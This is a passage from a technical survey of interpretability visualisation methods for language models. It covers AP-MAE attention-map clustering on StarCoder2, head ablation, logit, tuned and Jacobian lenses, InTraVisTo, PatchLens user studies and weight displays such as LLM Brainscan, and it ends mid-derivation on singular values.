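*Stream* prunes a finished model for one text at a time. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention has few links. On a sentence in which John gives a pen to Emma, the retrained GPT-2 has far fewer active cells than the original, and several heads appear almost entirely inactive, though some still show a diagonal. These maps are simpler without any pruning for display, but they show the retrained model's attention, and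 the original GPT-2 may have handled the sentence differently.

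## AP-MAE: a vision model that reads millions of attention heatmaps

Pruning makes a single long map small enough to draw, but it doesn't reduce the number of maps. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code. The smallest has 3 billion parameters and 30 layers of 24 heads, and the largest has 15 billion parameters and 40 layers of 48 heads. One pass produces 720 attention maps in the smallest model and 1,920 in the largest. Viewing the larger set at one second per map would take 32 minutes. People instead look at a few heads that they have picked by eye or by a metric, and they can't tell how typical those heads are.

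A computer can inspect attention maps instead. In 2019, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* trained a small image classifier on about 400 hand-labelled maps, on which it reached an F1 score of 0.86. But the classifier could recognise only the five types people had already named, and it put up to 61% of BERT's maps in the catch-all "heterogeneous" type, depending on the task. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues avoid the need for labels by training a vision model, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern Masked Autoencoder), to fill in missing parts of attention maps.

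### Hiding half of the map

The technique comes from image recognition. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) hid random patches of photographs and trained a network to reconstruct the missing pixels, which it can do only by learning which shapes tend to occur together. Katzy and colleagues treat an attention map as a greyscale photograph:

1. Cut a Java file to 256 tokens, remove 3 to 10 of them, and have StarCoder2 fill the gap. If it succeeds, keep the maps of a quarter of the heads in each layer.
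2. Take the logarithm of every attention weight and cut the 256-by-256 map into 64 patches of 32 by 32 cells. Drop the patches above the diagonal, which the causal mask leaves empty. That leaves 36.
3. Hide half of the patches. An encoder, which is a vision transformer with 24 layers and 101 million parameters, processes the visible ones, along with one extra vector that comes to summarise the map.
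4. A smaller decoder predicts the hidden patches from the encoder's output. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

The files came from a collection that excludes StarCoder2's training data. Katzy and colleagues trained a separate AP-MAE for each of the 3B, 7B and 15B models, using 72 million maps per model. The 3B model supplies 180 maps per completion, so its 72 million maps come from about 400,000 completions. Training took less than 100 hours of GPU time. After training, the summary vector represents each map with 512 numbers instead of the 32,896 attention weights in the lower triangle.

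### Why the logarithm was necessary

To test the second step, Katzy and colleagues trained an identical network on the raw attention weights. On a linear colour scale, its reconstruction of an example map was too faint to judge. Redrawing it on a logarithmic scale showed that the hidden patches were corrupted. The network trained on logarithms recovered the main lines of the map. The errors of the two reconstructions, 0.0005 for raw weights and 0.0033 for logarithms, can't be compared because they are in different units.

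A few large weights dominate the error when it is computed on the raw values. If the network is trained on squared error, as is common, predicting 0.8 for a weight of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01, while predicting 0 for a weight of 0.001 gives an error of only 0.000001. Training therefore does very little to improve the faint parts of the map. If the error is computed on the natural logarithms of the weights instead, the first mistake gives an error of about 0.014, and predicting 0.0001 for a weight of 0.001 gives 5.3.

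People who look at linear heatmaps have a similar problem. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token receives 52% of all attention on ordinary web text. In the last row of a 256-token map, that leaves an average of 0.0019 for each of the other 255 tokens, less than half a step on a scale of 256 shades. In the ablation, linear colours hid that the network had filled in half of the map wrongly. The maps of two language models could differ just as much and still look alike, so comparing them on a linear scale alone can't establish that two heads behave the same way.

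The logarithm also makes negligible weights more prominent, as a logarithmic colour scale does, so AP-MAE's codes may reflect faint structure that makes no difference to the model's output. Katzy and colleagues illustrate the ablation with a single map, so it is unclear how much the logarithm helps on maps without strong stripes.

### Transfer between model sizes

A 256-token text gives a map of the same size in every model, so an AP-MAE trained on one model's maps can process another's. The table shows the reconstruction error, multiplied by 1,000.

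| AP-MAE trained on | Maps from 3B | Maps from 7B | Maps from 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

Katzy and colleagues consider the increase in error from switching models minor because it is often within one standard deviation. That is a lenient standard, since the standard deviation measures how much individual errors vary, not how uncertain their average is. The error rises by only 7–9% between the 3B and 7B models, but by 22–40% when the 15B model is involved. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that the 15B model encodes position with a different setting from the other two. This could change the spacing of its diagonals, which may explain the larger increase.

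A comparison with a much simpler method would also help, such as filling each hidden patch with the average of all maps at that position. Many maps consist of a stripe at the first token and attention that fades with distance, and an average would reproduce both. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from finer patterns. All three models belong to one family, so the table provides no evidence about transfer to other families.

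### What the clusters contain

Katzy and colleagues then chose ten tasks in which StarCoder2 completes Java code, such as supplying a variable name, a number, a closing bracket or the end of a line. An eleventh task replaced the code with random tokens. With 10,000 texts per task, the 15B model produced 211 million maps. That was too many to cluster together, so they clustered each head's maps separately, about 110,000 per head. They used UMAP to reduce each map's encoding from 512 numbers to 8, then grouped the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance.

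Because of this shortcut, clusters in different heads have no defined relation to each other. The method can count how many kinds of map a head produces, but not how common a pattern is across the model. Most heads in the 3B model had only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7B model had more, especially in later layers. The 15B model had fewer of these heads than the 7B.

Katzy and colleagues then looked at examples from the clusters and named the patterns. Some clusters had vertical lines, which earlier work had linked to rare words or single letters. Another had its strongest attention on the preceding few tokens, with alternating bands further out, and they compared it to an induction head. The resemblance is weak evidence, because an induction head's target can be anywhere earlier in the text. The clearest pattern in the maps from random tokens also looked like this cluster. Random tokens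 rarely repeat, so the pattern probably depends on position rather than repetition. Computing the induction scores of these heads would show whether they are induction heads.

The squares did not appear with random tokens, and Katzy and colleagues suggest that they may indicate meaningful computation. But random tokens also lack Java's brackets, indentation and repeated line breaks, so the squares might only reflect the file's layout. Testing text with the layout of code but meaningless names would help to show which explanation is right. Squares of different sizes also ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder encoding each map as a whole instead of in parts, though clustering each head separately would keep squares from different heads apart regardless of the encoding.

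Even the number of clusters can depend on a human decision. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clustered the attention heads of a protein language model. One standard criterion indicated three groups and another indicated two, and the paper used three because they were easier to interpret. A head's pattern may also be a poor guide to its importance. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* found a correlation of only 0.015 between a BERT head having heterogeneous maps and being among the heads that most consistently survived pruning.

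### Predicting mistakes from the maps

If the clusters capture something relevant to the task, they might help predict whether StarCoder2 is about to make a mistake. For each of the ten code tasks, Katzy and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict whether a completion was correct, using only the cluster that each head's map fell into. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The trees were right 55–60% of the time for variable names, true-or-false values, text strings and random gaps. They did best on line endings, with just over 70% for the 15B model.

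These results show that the maps contain some information about correctness, but not much for most tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) addressed a related problem with activations instead of attention maps. It used a model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the program the model was about to write would pass its tests. The prediction had an AUC of 0.881, meaning that it ranked a random success above a random failure 88.1% of the time. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. These scores aren't comparable with Katzy and colleagues' because the tasks and measures differ, but the prompt-length result shows that a superficial cue can predict correctness better than chance. Katzy and colleagues' texts all have the same length, which rules out that cue, but the position of the gap could still be one. A more demanding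 baseline would be the probability that StarCoder2 itself assigns to its chosen token, which requires no extra computation.

Katzy and colleagues also trained AP-MAE only on maps from correct completions, as a precaution, because unusual maps might have disrupted training. The encoder therefore had to summarise maps from failed completions without having trained on any, and it may have missed whatever distinguishes them. The researchers suggest that the same choice could help detect anomalies, since a map that AP-MAE reconstructs badly might indicate a problem.

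### Removing heads

To find out which heads the trees relied on, Katzy and colleagues computed SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. A few heads mattered for each task, and they differed from task to task. Because SHAP values explain the trees rather than StarCoder2, they also tested the heads directly by setting the output of up to 800 of them to zero and running the model on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

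Removing a few heads with extreme SHAP values improved the results. The largest net gain was 271 completions, for line endings in the 15B model, which is the 13.6% reported in the paper. For text strings, the largest was 112, in the 3B model. Removing more of these heads made performance collapse. The 3B model had no correct line endings after losing 400 heads with positive values or 200 with negative ones. Removing random heads caused a gradual decline instead.

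The gain depends on the even mix of right and wrong completions. Suppose removing some heads corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 13% of the correct answers. On the balanced sample, with 1,000 completions of each kind, this is a net gain of 270 correct answers. If the model is normally right 90% of the time, removing the same heads would correct 40 out of 1,000 ordinary completions and spoil 117, for a net loss of 77.

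In the line-ending task, the right answer is apparently always the same kind of token, so any damage that made StarCoder2 more likely to end a line would raise its score, even if it then ended lines in the wrong places elsewhere. Counting those misplaced endings would show whether this happened. Removing heads with positive values helped, which is puzzling because the trees associated those heads with correct answers. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing heads settles the competition, but they have not tested this.

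The basic effect is real, though. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* had already found that making a single head's attention uniform could raise scores by up to 1.2%. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, used a stricter procedure. They chose at most three heads to remove using one set of examples, then measured accuracy on another set with the ordinary mix of easy and hard questions. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points in all 12 reported combinations of three small language models and four tasks.

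They also offer an explanation, in which two tasks need opposite things from the same input. Suppose task A should ignore an input $U$, which is always 1 or −1, while task B should multiply it by $a$. A simple model that has to use one multiplier $w$ for both tasks minimises

$$w^2 + (w-a)^2$$

and the best compromise is $w = a/2$, with an error of $a^2/4$ on each task. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in a simplified attention model, training concentrates such a conflicting input in particular heads. If one head holds all of $w$, removing it reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to $a^2$. They don't claim that this is what happens in real language models. But if it is, heads whose removal improves line endings should be needed for something else, and a fair test would measure the other tasks as well.

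Setting a head's output to zero can itself disrupt the model, because later layers never encounter that value in training. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B most important for school maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were fixed at their average, so the choice of method made little difference. That may not hold for StarCoder2, which collapsed after hundreds of heads were removed.

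Katzy and colleagues recommend AP-MAE as a low-compute way to choose which heads to study with slower methods. Nguyen and colleagues found their heads by removing each one in turn, without using attention maps. Doing this for all 1,920 heads of the largest StarCoder2, with 2,000 examples per head, would take 3.84 million completions, so a reliable shortcut would be valuable. Running both methods on the same model would show whether they pick the same heads.

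### Java and 256 tokens

Katzy and colleagues chose Java because a parser can find thousands of comparable gaps in it. Parsers for ordinary language make more mistakes, and we don't know how those mistakes would affect the clusters. Some patterns, including the squares, may be specific to code.

The fixed length of 256 tokens is a bigger restriction, because processing every cell at full resolution depends on it. A map of 10,000 tokens would have about 49,000 patches on and below the diagonal instead of 36. Shrinking that map to 256 by 256 would merge about 1,500 cells into each pixel, so AP-MAE would learn distortions from the pooling along with the head's patterns.

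## InTraVisTo: activations shown layer by layer as words

An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. Seeing that requires looking at the activations, especially the residual stream. A plain heatmap of the residual stream is nearly unreadable because its coordinates have no evident meaning. A reader may notice that coordinate 1,415 is large for one token but cannot tell what that coordinate represents.

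The colours are also a problem. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured about 40,000 activations in one layer of Llama-2-7B. The last two columns of the table show some of these activations' sizes as shades numbered from 0 (palest) to 255 (darkest).

| Activation | Size | Shade on a full linear scale | Shade if the scale stops at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
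| Largest | 2,622 | 255 | 255 |
| 2nd largest | 1,547 | 150 | 255 |
| 10th largest | 45.7 | 4 | 255 |
| 100th largest | 10.6 | 1 | 255 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 0 | 255 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0 | 46 |

On the full scale, all but about 100 of the 40,000 activations get the palest shade. Capping the scale makes the ordinary ones visible. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations occupy two fixed coordinates at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they barely change from text to text. Sun and colleagues found that setting four of them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite, while setting them to their average values kept perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, so a display of that text can leave them out. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large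 Language Models*, traced them to a single input channel of one feed-forward block. The block produces them when that channel's value is extreme enough.

A capped heatmap is still a picture of unlabelled coordinates. The usual solution is to translate each vector into a word.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes the output step that normally follows the last layer and applies it to the vector after an earlier one:

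$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling and $W_U$ is its output matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, and ignore the rescaling. Its output matrix contains the vectors (0, 2) for "the", (1.5, 1.5) for "Italy" and (2, 0) for "Rome". At the last token of "The Colosseum is in", the residual stream is (0, 1) after layer 1, (1, 1) after layer 2 and (2, 0) after layer 3. After layer 2, the scores are 2 for "the", 3 for "Italy" and 2 for "Rome", and the softmax gives "Italy" a probability of 0.58. The last column of the table shows the most likely word at each layer. The other two columns are invented, as if the vocabulary were larger.

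| | Colosseum | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After layer 3** | is | located | Rome (0.72) |
| **After layer 2** | stadium | now | Italy (0.58) |
| **After layer 1** | eum | was | the (0.57) |

The top row contains the model's real predictions for the next token, which is why "is" appears under "Colosseum". In the middle row, "stadium" is an unlikely next word. It might reflect information the model has computed about the Colosseum that later tokens can use, but the table alone can't establish that.

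The lens works only if the earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose layer 1 stored its two numbers in the opposite order. The vector (0, 1) would mean (1, 0), and the correct reading would be "Rome" instead of "the". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists BLOOM and OPT as models on which the lens fails entirely.

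The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

In the example, $A_1$ would swap the two numbers back. Training adjusts the corrections until each layer's readout is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The resulting readouts have much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens, but training also rewards a correction for producing the final answer at an early layer, even if the model has not reached it by then.

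The two lenses disagree most in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in these layers the logit lens mostly shows words outside the 1,000 most frequent, probably just because most of the vocabulary is outside that group. The tuned lens mostly shows frequent words. To check whether the tuned lens's training artificially favoured frequent words, the researchers changed how often those words updated the lens's corrections. The results stayed the same, and they concluded that the early layers really do contain guesses of frequent words.

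Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. When they removed the lens's constant vector, its readouts became nearly identical to the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every text, so the improvement in those layers came from information about which words are common in general. The two papers used different models, and repeating this test on the first paper's models would show whether its frequent words have the same source.

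### InTraVisTo's grid of words

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that draws such a grid for a text and lets the user edit it. It puts the tokens along the bottom and the layers above them, so each column starts with the input token and ends with the predicted token. Each cell contains the most likely word, and a darker blue means a higher probability. Colour can instead show how uncertain the readout is, or how much a block contributed. Users can also decode only what the attention or feed-forward block added, to separate a layer's contribution from what was already there.

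The tool needs no training. GPT-2 uses one matrix to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, but Mistral and Llama models use two different ones. Early layers tend to be more readable with the input matrix and late layers with the output matrix. By default, InTraVisTo blends them:

$$W^{(\ell)} = \left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\top} + \frac{\ell}{L}\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

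At layer 8 of 32, the blend is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix. Brunello and colleagues rejected the tuned lens partly because it would limit InTraVisTo to models that have a trained lens. But the model never uses the blended matrix, and the blend changes what a cell means from layer to layer. The word shown is mainly the token just read in early layers and the next token in late layers, while in the middle layers it could be either.

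Massive activations also affect the displayed words, because InTraVisTo divides each vector by its root-mean-square size before decoding. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, one value of 2,622 makes that size at least 41, which shrinks an ordinary activation of 0.2 to 0.005. The word shown for a token with a massive activation therefore depends mostly on one or two coordinates that hardly vary with the text. InTraVisTo has an option to hide the start token.

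### A misplaced 8

Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse the number 13843234. The correct answer is 43234831, but the model wrote 43234381, with a 3 where the 8 belonged. In the grid, the probabilities usually jump from low to high a few layers before the end. For the wrong digit, the jump came one layer later than for the others, and the final probability looked lower. Decoding the feed-forward blocks separately showed an 8 around layer 29. The researchers suggested that this block had added the right digit, but too weakly to replace the 3.

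They then replaced the "3" in the residual stream with an "8". If $e_3$ and $e_8$ are the normalized vectors for the two digits, the edit is

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h + (h\cdot e_3)(e_8 - e_3)$$

which removes the part of $h$ along $e_3$ and adds the same amount of $e_8$. The table shows some of the resulting grid, with later layers at the top. The headings are the digits the model had just read.

| | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
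|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Later layers** | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | line break |
| | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | (blank) |
| | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | (blank) |
| | 4 | 4 | ainer | widet | (blank) |
| **Earlier layers** | uto | widet | ainer | lonely | (blank) |

The second column now ends in 8, and the next two digits are also right. In the last column, a line break would have ended the number correctly, but a 3 replaces it further up. The full output was 432348313, which is the correct answer with an extra 3 at the end. A caption in the paper omits this 3, but the grid includes it. The blended decoder makes the lower rows ambiguous. The "4" in the second column may be a guess at the next digit or the 4 that the model had just read.

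The edit shows that the model can finish the reversal once it has the right digit. It is weaker evidence for the explanation involving layer 29, because pushing a late layer towards 8 would probably produce an 8 whatever had caused the mistake. A better test would be to strengthen only layer 29's feed-forward output and see whether the model then produces an 8. Injecting a 7 as a control would show how readily the model outputs any injected digit.

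### How wide to draw a flow

InTraVisTo's second display is a Sankey diagram, in which bands of varying width connect the components. It is meant to show which components contributed most to a prediction. The tool starts with the whole flow at the predicted token and works down, dividing it at each block according to the lengths of the vectors:

$$s_{\mathrm{att}} = \frac{\|\delta_{\mathrm{att}}\|}{\|\delta_{\mathrm{att}}\| + \|x\|}$$

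Here $\delta_{\mathrm{att}}$ is what the attention block adds and $x$ is the residual stream before it. The feed-forward share has the same form. The feed-forward block works within one position, so its flow rejoins the same column below. The attention flow spreads over earlier tokens in proportion to the average attention of the layer's heads.

Suppose the attention block adds a vector of length 2.5 to a residual stream of length 7.5, so its share is 25%. If the heads give on average 0.6 of their attention to the first token, 0.3 to the second and 0.1 to the current one, the first token receives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 of the flow and the second 0.075. The current token receives the remaining 0.775, of which 0.75 comes directly through the residual stream. Attention rollout is similar, but it always sets attention's share to 50%.

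The widths ignore direction, so a block that cancels part of the stream gets as wide a band as one that reinforces it. They also depend on how long the stream already is. An update of length 10 gets a 33% share beside a stream of length 20, but only 0.4% beside a massive activation of 2,622. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Mistral-7B too, at the start token, punctuation and some common words, so bands at those tokens aren't comparable with bands elsewhere.

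In the digit example, the feed-forward block with the 8 had a flow of 1.7%, compared with at least 1.8% for the other contributions in that layer. Brunello and colleagues read this as a sign that the block contributed slightly too little. A gap of 0.1 percentage points in one text is too small to support this reading without the same figures for digits the model got right.

### Paths and pruned graphs

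A Sankey diagram of all 32 layers would be very tall, so the published examples show only the top five.

*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) draws each token as a path across the screen, with one point per layer. The points are placed with t-SNE, and each can be labelled with the nearest words in GPT-2's embedding matrix. In the middle layers, the labels are mostly function words such as "of" and "in". In the last layer, they are odd words such as "SPONSORED", so Singh and Mueller conclude that the final vectors lose semantic clarity. But GPT-2 computes sensible predictions from those same vectors. The odd labels probably arise because the nearest-word search compares only the directions of vectors, whereas the output step also depends on the lengths of the word vectors.

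The tool can also compare the path of one earlier token when the user selects two different output words. In one example, the paths for "of" diverge, which Singh and Mueller attribute to the model recomputing earlier tokens as the text grows. But because of GPT-2's causal mask, recomputing "of" after the same preceding text gives the same vectors. The difference in the plot probably comes from t-SNE, which can place the same point differently when the points around it change. Comparing the original 768-number vectors would show whether they differ.

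*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, traces a prediction back from the last layer and leaves out most of the model, keeping only the attention links and feed-forward blocks whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. Clicking on a remaining point gives its logit-lens reading, and clicking on a link identifies the head most responsible for it. In one example, the small model OPT-125m has to complete the year in which a war that began in 1732 ended, and the tool shows a feed-forward block in layer 10 promoting numbers above 32. Estimating contributions from a single run makes the method about 100 times faster than patching, but it also means that the method doesn't test them. The graph also depends on the threshold, so a component that seems to disappear may only have fallen just below it.

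### Whether people learn from such displays

The best evidence concerns Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 small in a web browser. It draws the path from a user's text through the model's components to the probabilities for the next word. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to use the tool, read a blog post or watch a video series. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions without notes.

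The 90 people in the analysis formed three equal groups. Those who used the tool got 73.3% of the questions right, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, despite scoring lower.

The tests were one-sided, checking only whether the tool did better, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, some for failing simple questions about the material. Those questions differed between groups, so the filter may have been stricter for some groups than for others. The result still favours an interactive display over a blog post or video for teaching how a transformer works.

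Later, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) combined the logit lens with patching, so that users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid of decoded words to another's and see how the prediction changes. The researchers compared it with Transformer Explainer in a study of 61 non-experts.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
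| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers runs from 2.78 fewer with PatchLens to 0.34 more. PatchLens may therefore teach less, and is very unlikely to teach much more. It did get people to experiment, although its tutorial also encouraged them to write prompts. Both quizzes covered how language models work in general, not whether people draw correct conclusions from a word in a middle layer, which is what researchers use these grids for.

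### What the output step reads and what later layers use

In a workshop before the PatchLens study, a philosophy student gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly at several middle layers, but the last layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens shows only which words the output step would produce from each layer's vectors, so this result doesn't establish that the model considered a gender stereotype and rejected it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, decoded words show at most what information one can recover from an activation, not what the model uses.

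Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For one, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". They compared the logit and tuned lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens, which asks how a small change to a vector would alter the model's later output. For each layer, they computed the matrix of these effects,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

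and averaged it over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of a token $t$ and the same or a later token $t'$. The readout is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. With no correction ($J_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix), this is the logit lens.

On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the model's depth, and "Mars" and "red" after that. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward. It predicts the model's output best of the three, so it tends to hide the intermediate steps. Across six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate word most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. On two sets, the logit lens was almost as reliable as the Jacobian lens.

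Anthropic also tested the lenses by editing the residual stream on questions with several steps. Removing the part along the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the part along either other lens's vector. Swapping one intermediate word for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's vectors. So even when a logit-lens grid shows the right word, the logit lens's vector for that word may only partly match the direction that later layers use. Anthropic was testing its own method, on prompts with single-word intermediates chosen in advance, but it has released the code and the prompts.

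Such an exchange changes only the parts of a vector along two word vectors, while the patching in PatchLens replaces the entire vector. In a PatchLens example with Llama 3.1 70B, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying it into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues take this to show that the output depended on the words in the cell. But the decisive part might be something the lens doesn't display, a problem that the narrower exchange avoids.

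The Jacobian lens also favours some directions over others. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that it favours directions whose effects are large, last over many tokens and stay similar across contexts, and they confirmed this in four open models. Because the lens uses a matrix averaged over texts, information that matters in only one kind of context can cancel out, and the average matrix may behave unlike the matrix for any single text.

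The grid can also omit something the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose a suitable next word, but "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout. When they gave it the same passage and asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model evidently used the tense in both cases. The researchers also split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part made of a few word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it brought a different item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The word part therefore largely determines what the model can report, but a grid of words leaves out most of the vector.

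## LLM Brainscan and the Pythia checkpoints: weights during training

A picture of a model's weights describes the model itself, whatever text it is processing, unlike an attention map or a grid of decoded words. *LLM Brainscan* (2026), an installation by Ben Swift of the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, trains a small transformer live in a gallery and displays each weight as its own pixel.

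### Thirty million weights on one screen

Swift sized the model at roughly 30 million weights to fit an 8K display, which has about 33.2 million pixels (7,680 by 4,320), with one pixel per weight. Negative weights are blue and positive ones orange, and both get brighter further from zero. A strip along the bottom shows the generated text, with each token coloured by the model's confidence. The model handles text one byte at a time, so its vocabulary needs only 256 symbols. If each symbol had a vector of 512 numbers, the vocabulary would take up about 131,000 pixels. At the same vector size, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take up 25.6 million, about three quarters of the screen.

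The display begins as even speckle with a blank text strip. Midway through the week it shows horizontal bands and half-coherent English, and by the end the bands are strong and the prose is fluent. Swift reports that the weights took on their structure within the first day and then changed little, while the text kept improving. Swift also describes features that appeared and disappeared, and parts of the network that learned at different speeds. These are a viewer's impressions and are not backed by measurements. Nobody could repeat the run exactly, because visitors can speak into a microphone and their words become part of the training text.

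A larger model with 7 billion weights would fill about 211 such screens, and one with 70 billion would fill about 2,110. Showing all 7 billion weights on one screen would mean averaging about 211 of them per pixel. Most weights are small and lie on both sides of zero, so they would largely cancel. If they were independent, the averages would be about 15 times smaller than typical weights, and the screen would be nearly black.

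Even at full resolution, the viewer's eye averages some neighbouring pixels. On a screen 1.5 metres wide, each pixel is about 0.2 mm across, too small for most people to make out from more than a metre away.

### Why neighbouring pixels need not be related

The order of the neurons in a weight matrix doesn't show which neurons are related, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show parts of the same object. Each neuron in a feed-forward block reads the residual stream through one row of a matrix and writes back through one column of another. Suppose neuron A reads with weights (2, −1) and writes 3 times its value, while neuron B reads with (0, 1) and writes −1 times its value. For the input (1, 1), both neurons have the value 1, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Listing B before A in both matrices changes their pictures but not the output, for this or any other input.

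GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward block, and the number of ways to order them without changing the block's output has more than 9,000 digits. The heads in a layer can also be reordered this way. During one training run, each weight keeps the same pixel, so a viewer can follow it over time. But two models trained from different random starting points will generally have similar neurons in different places, so comparing their screens pixel by pixel means little.

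Swift's bands may be rows with unusually large weights, since such a row looks bright wherever it sits in the matrix. They may also come from the layout, which tiles different kinds of matrices across the screen. Shuffling the weights within each matrix would remove bands caused by unusual rows but not those caused by the layout.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) discusses such problems for image-recognition networks. It compares weights to a compiled computer program, in which every instruction is present but the variable names are gone. People often draw the first layer of an image network because its weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the picture. Deeper layers are harder to visualize because a weight means little until one knows what the neurons at both ends represent, important interactions often pass through several layers, and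 there are too many weights to inspect.

For the first problem, Voss and colleagues labelled each neuron with a synthetic image that excites it strongly. For the second, they multiplied the matrices of adjacent layers to obtain "expanded weights", which connect neurons that aren't direct neighbours. This usually ignores the nonlinear steps in between and can mislead. One neuron in their network detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In the expanded weights, the two cases cancel, so the neuron seems unconnected to detectors that drive it. For the third problem, they looked at the largest weights or reduced many weights to a few components. They didn't know how much of the network's behaviour depended on the long tail of small weights.

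### Singular values and stable rank

Expanded weights suit attention heads well because no nonlinear step separates the query matrix from the key matrix. Their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$, is the QK circuit from the first section, and it is easier to interpret than its two factors. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, points out that one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and undo it in the keys without changing the attention scores. This can change how $W_Q$ and $W_K$ look when plotted separately, but it leaves their product the same.

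Pythia-1.4B, an open model that researchers often use to study training, has 24 layers of 16 heads and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Each head's product $W_{QK}$ is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with 4.2 million cells. At one pixel per cell, all 384 matrices would fill 49 screens at 8K resolution. Because the matrices are so large, researchers summarise each one by its singular values.

Any matrix splits into channels, each with a strength (its singular value $\sigma_i$) and a direction at either end. For $W_{QK}$, the attention score before scaling is

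$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_q)(v_i\cdot x_k)$$

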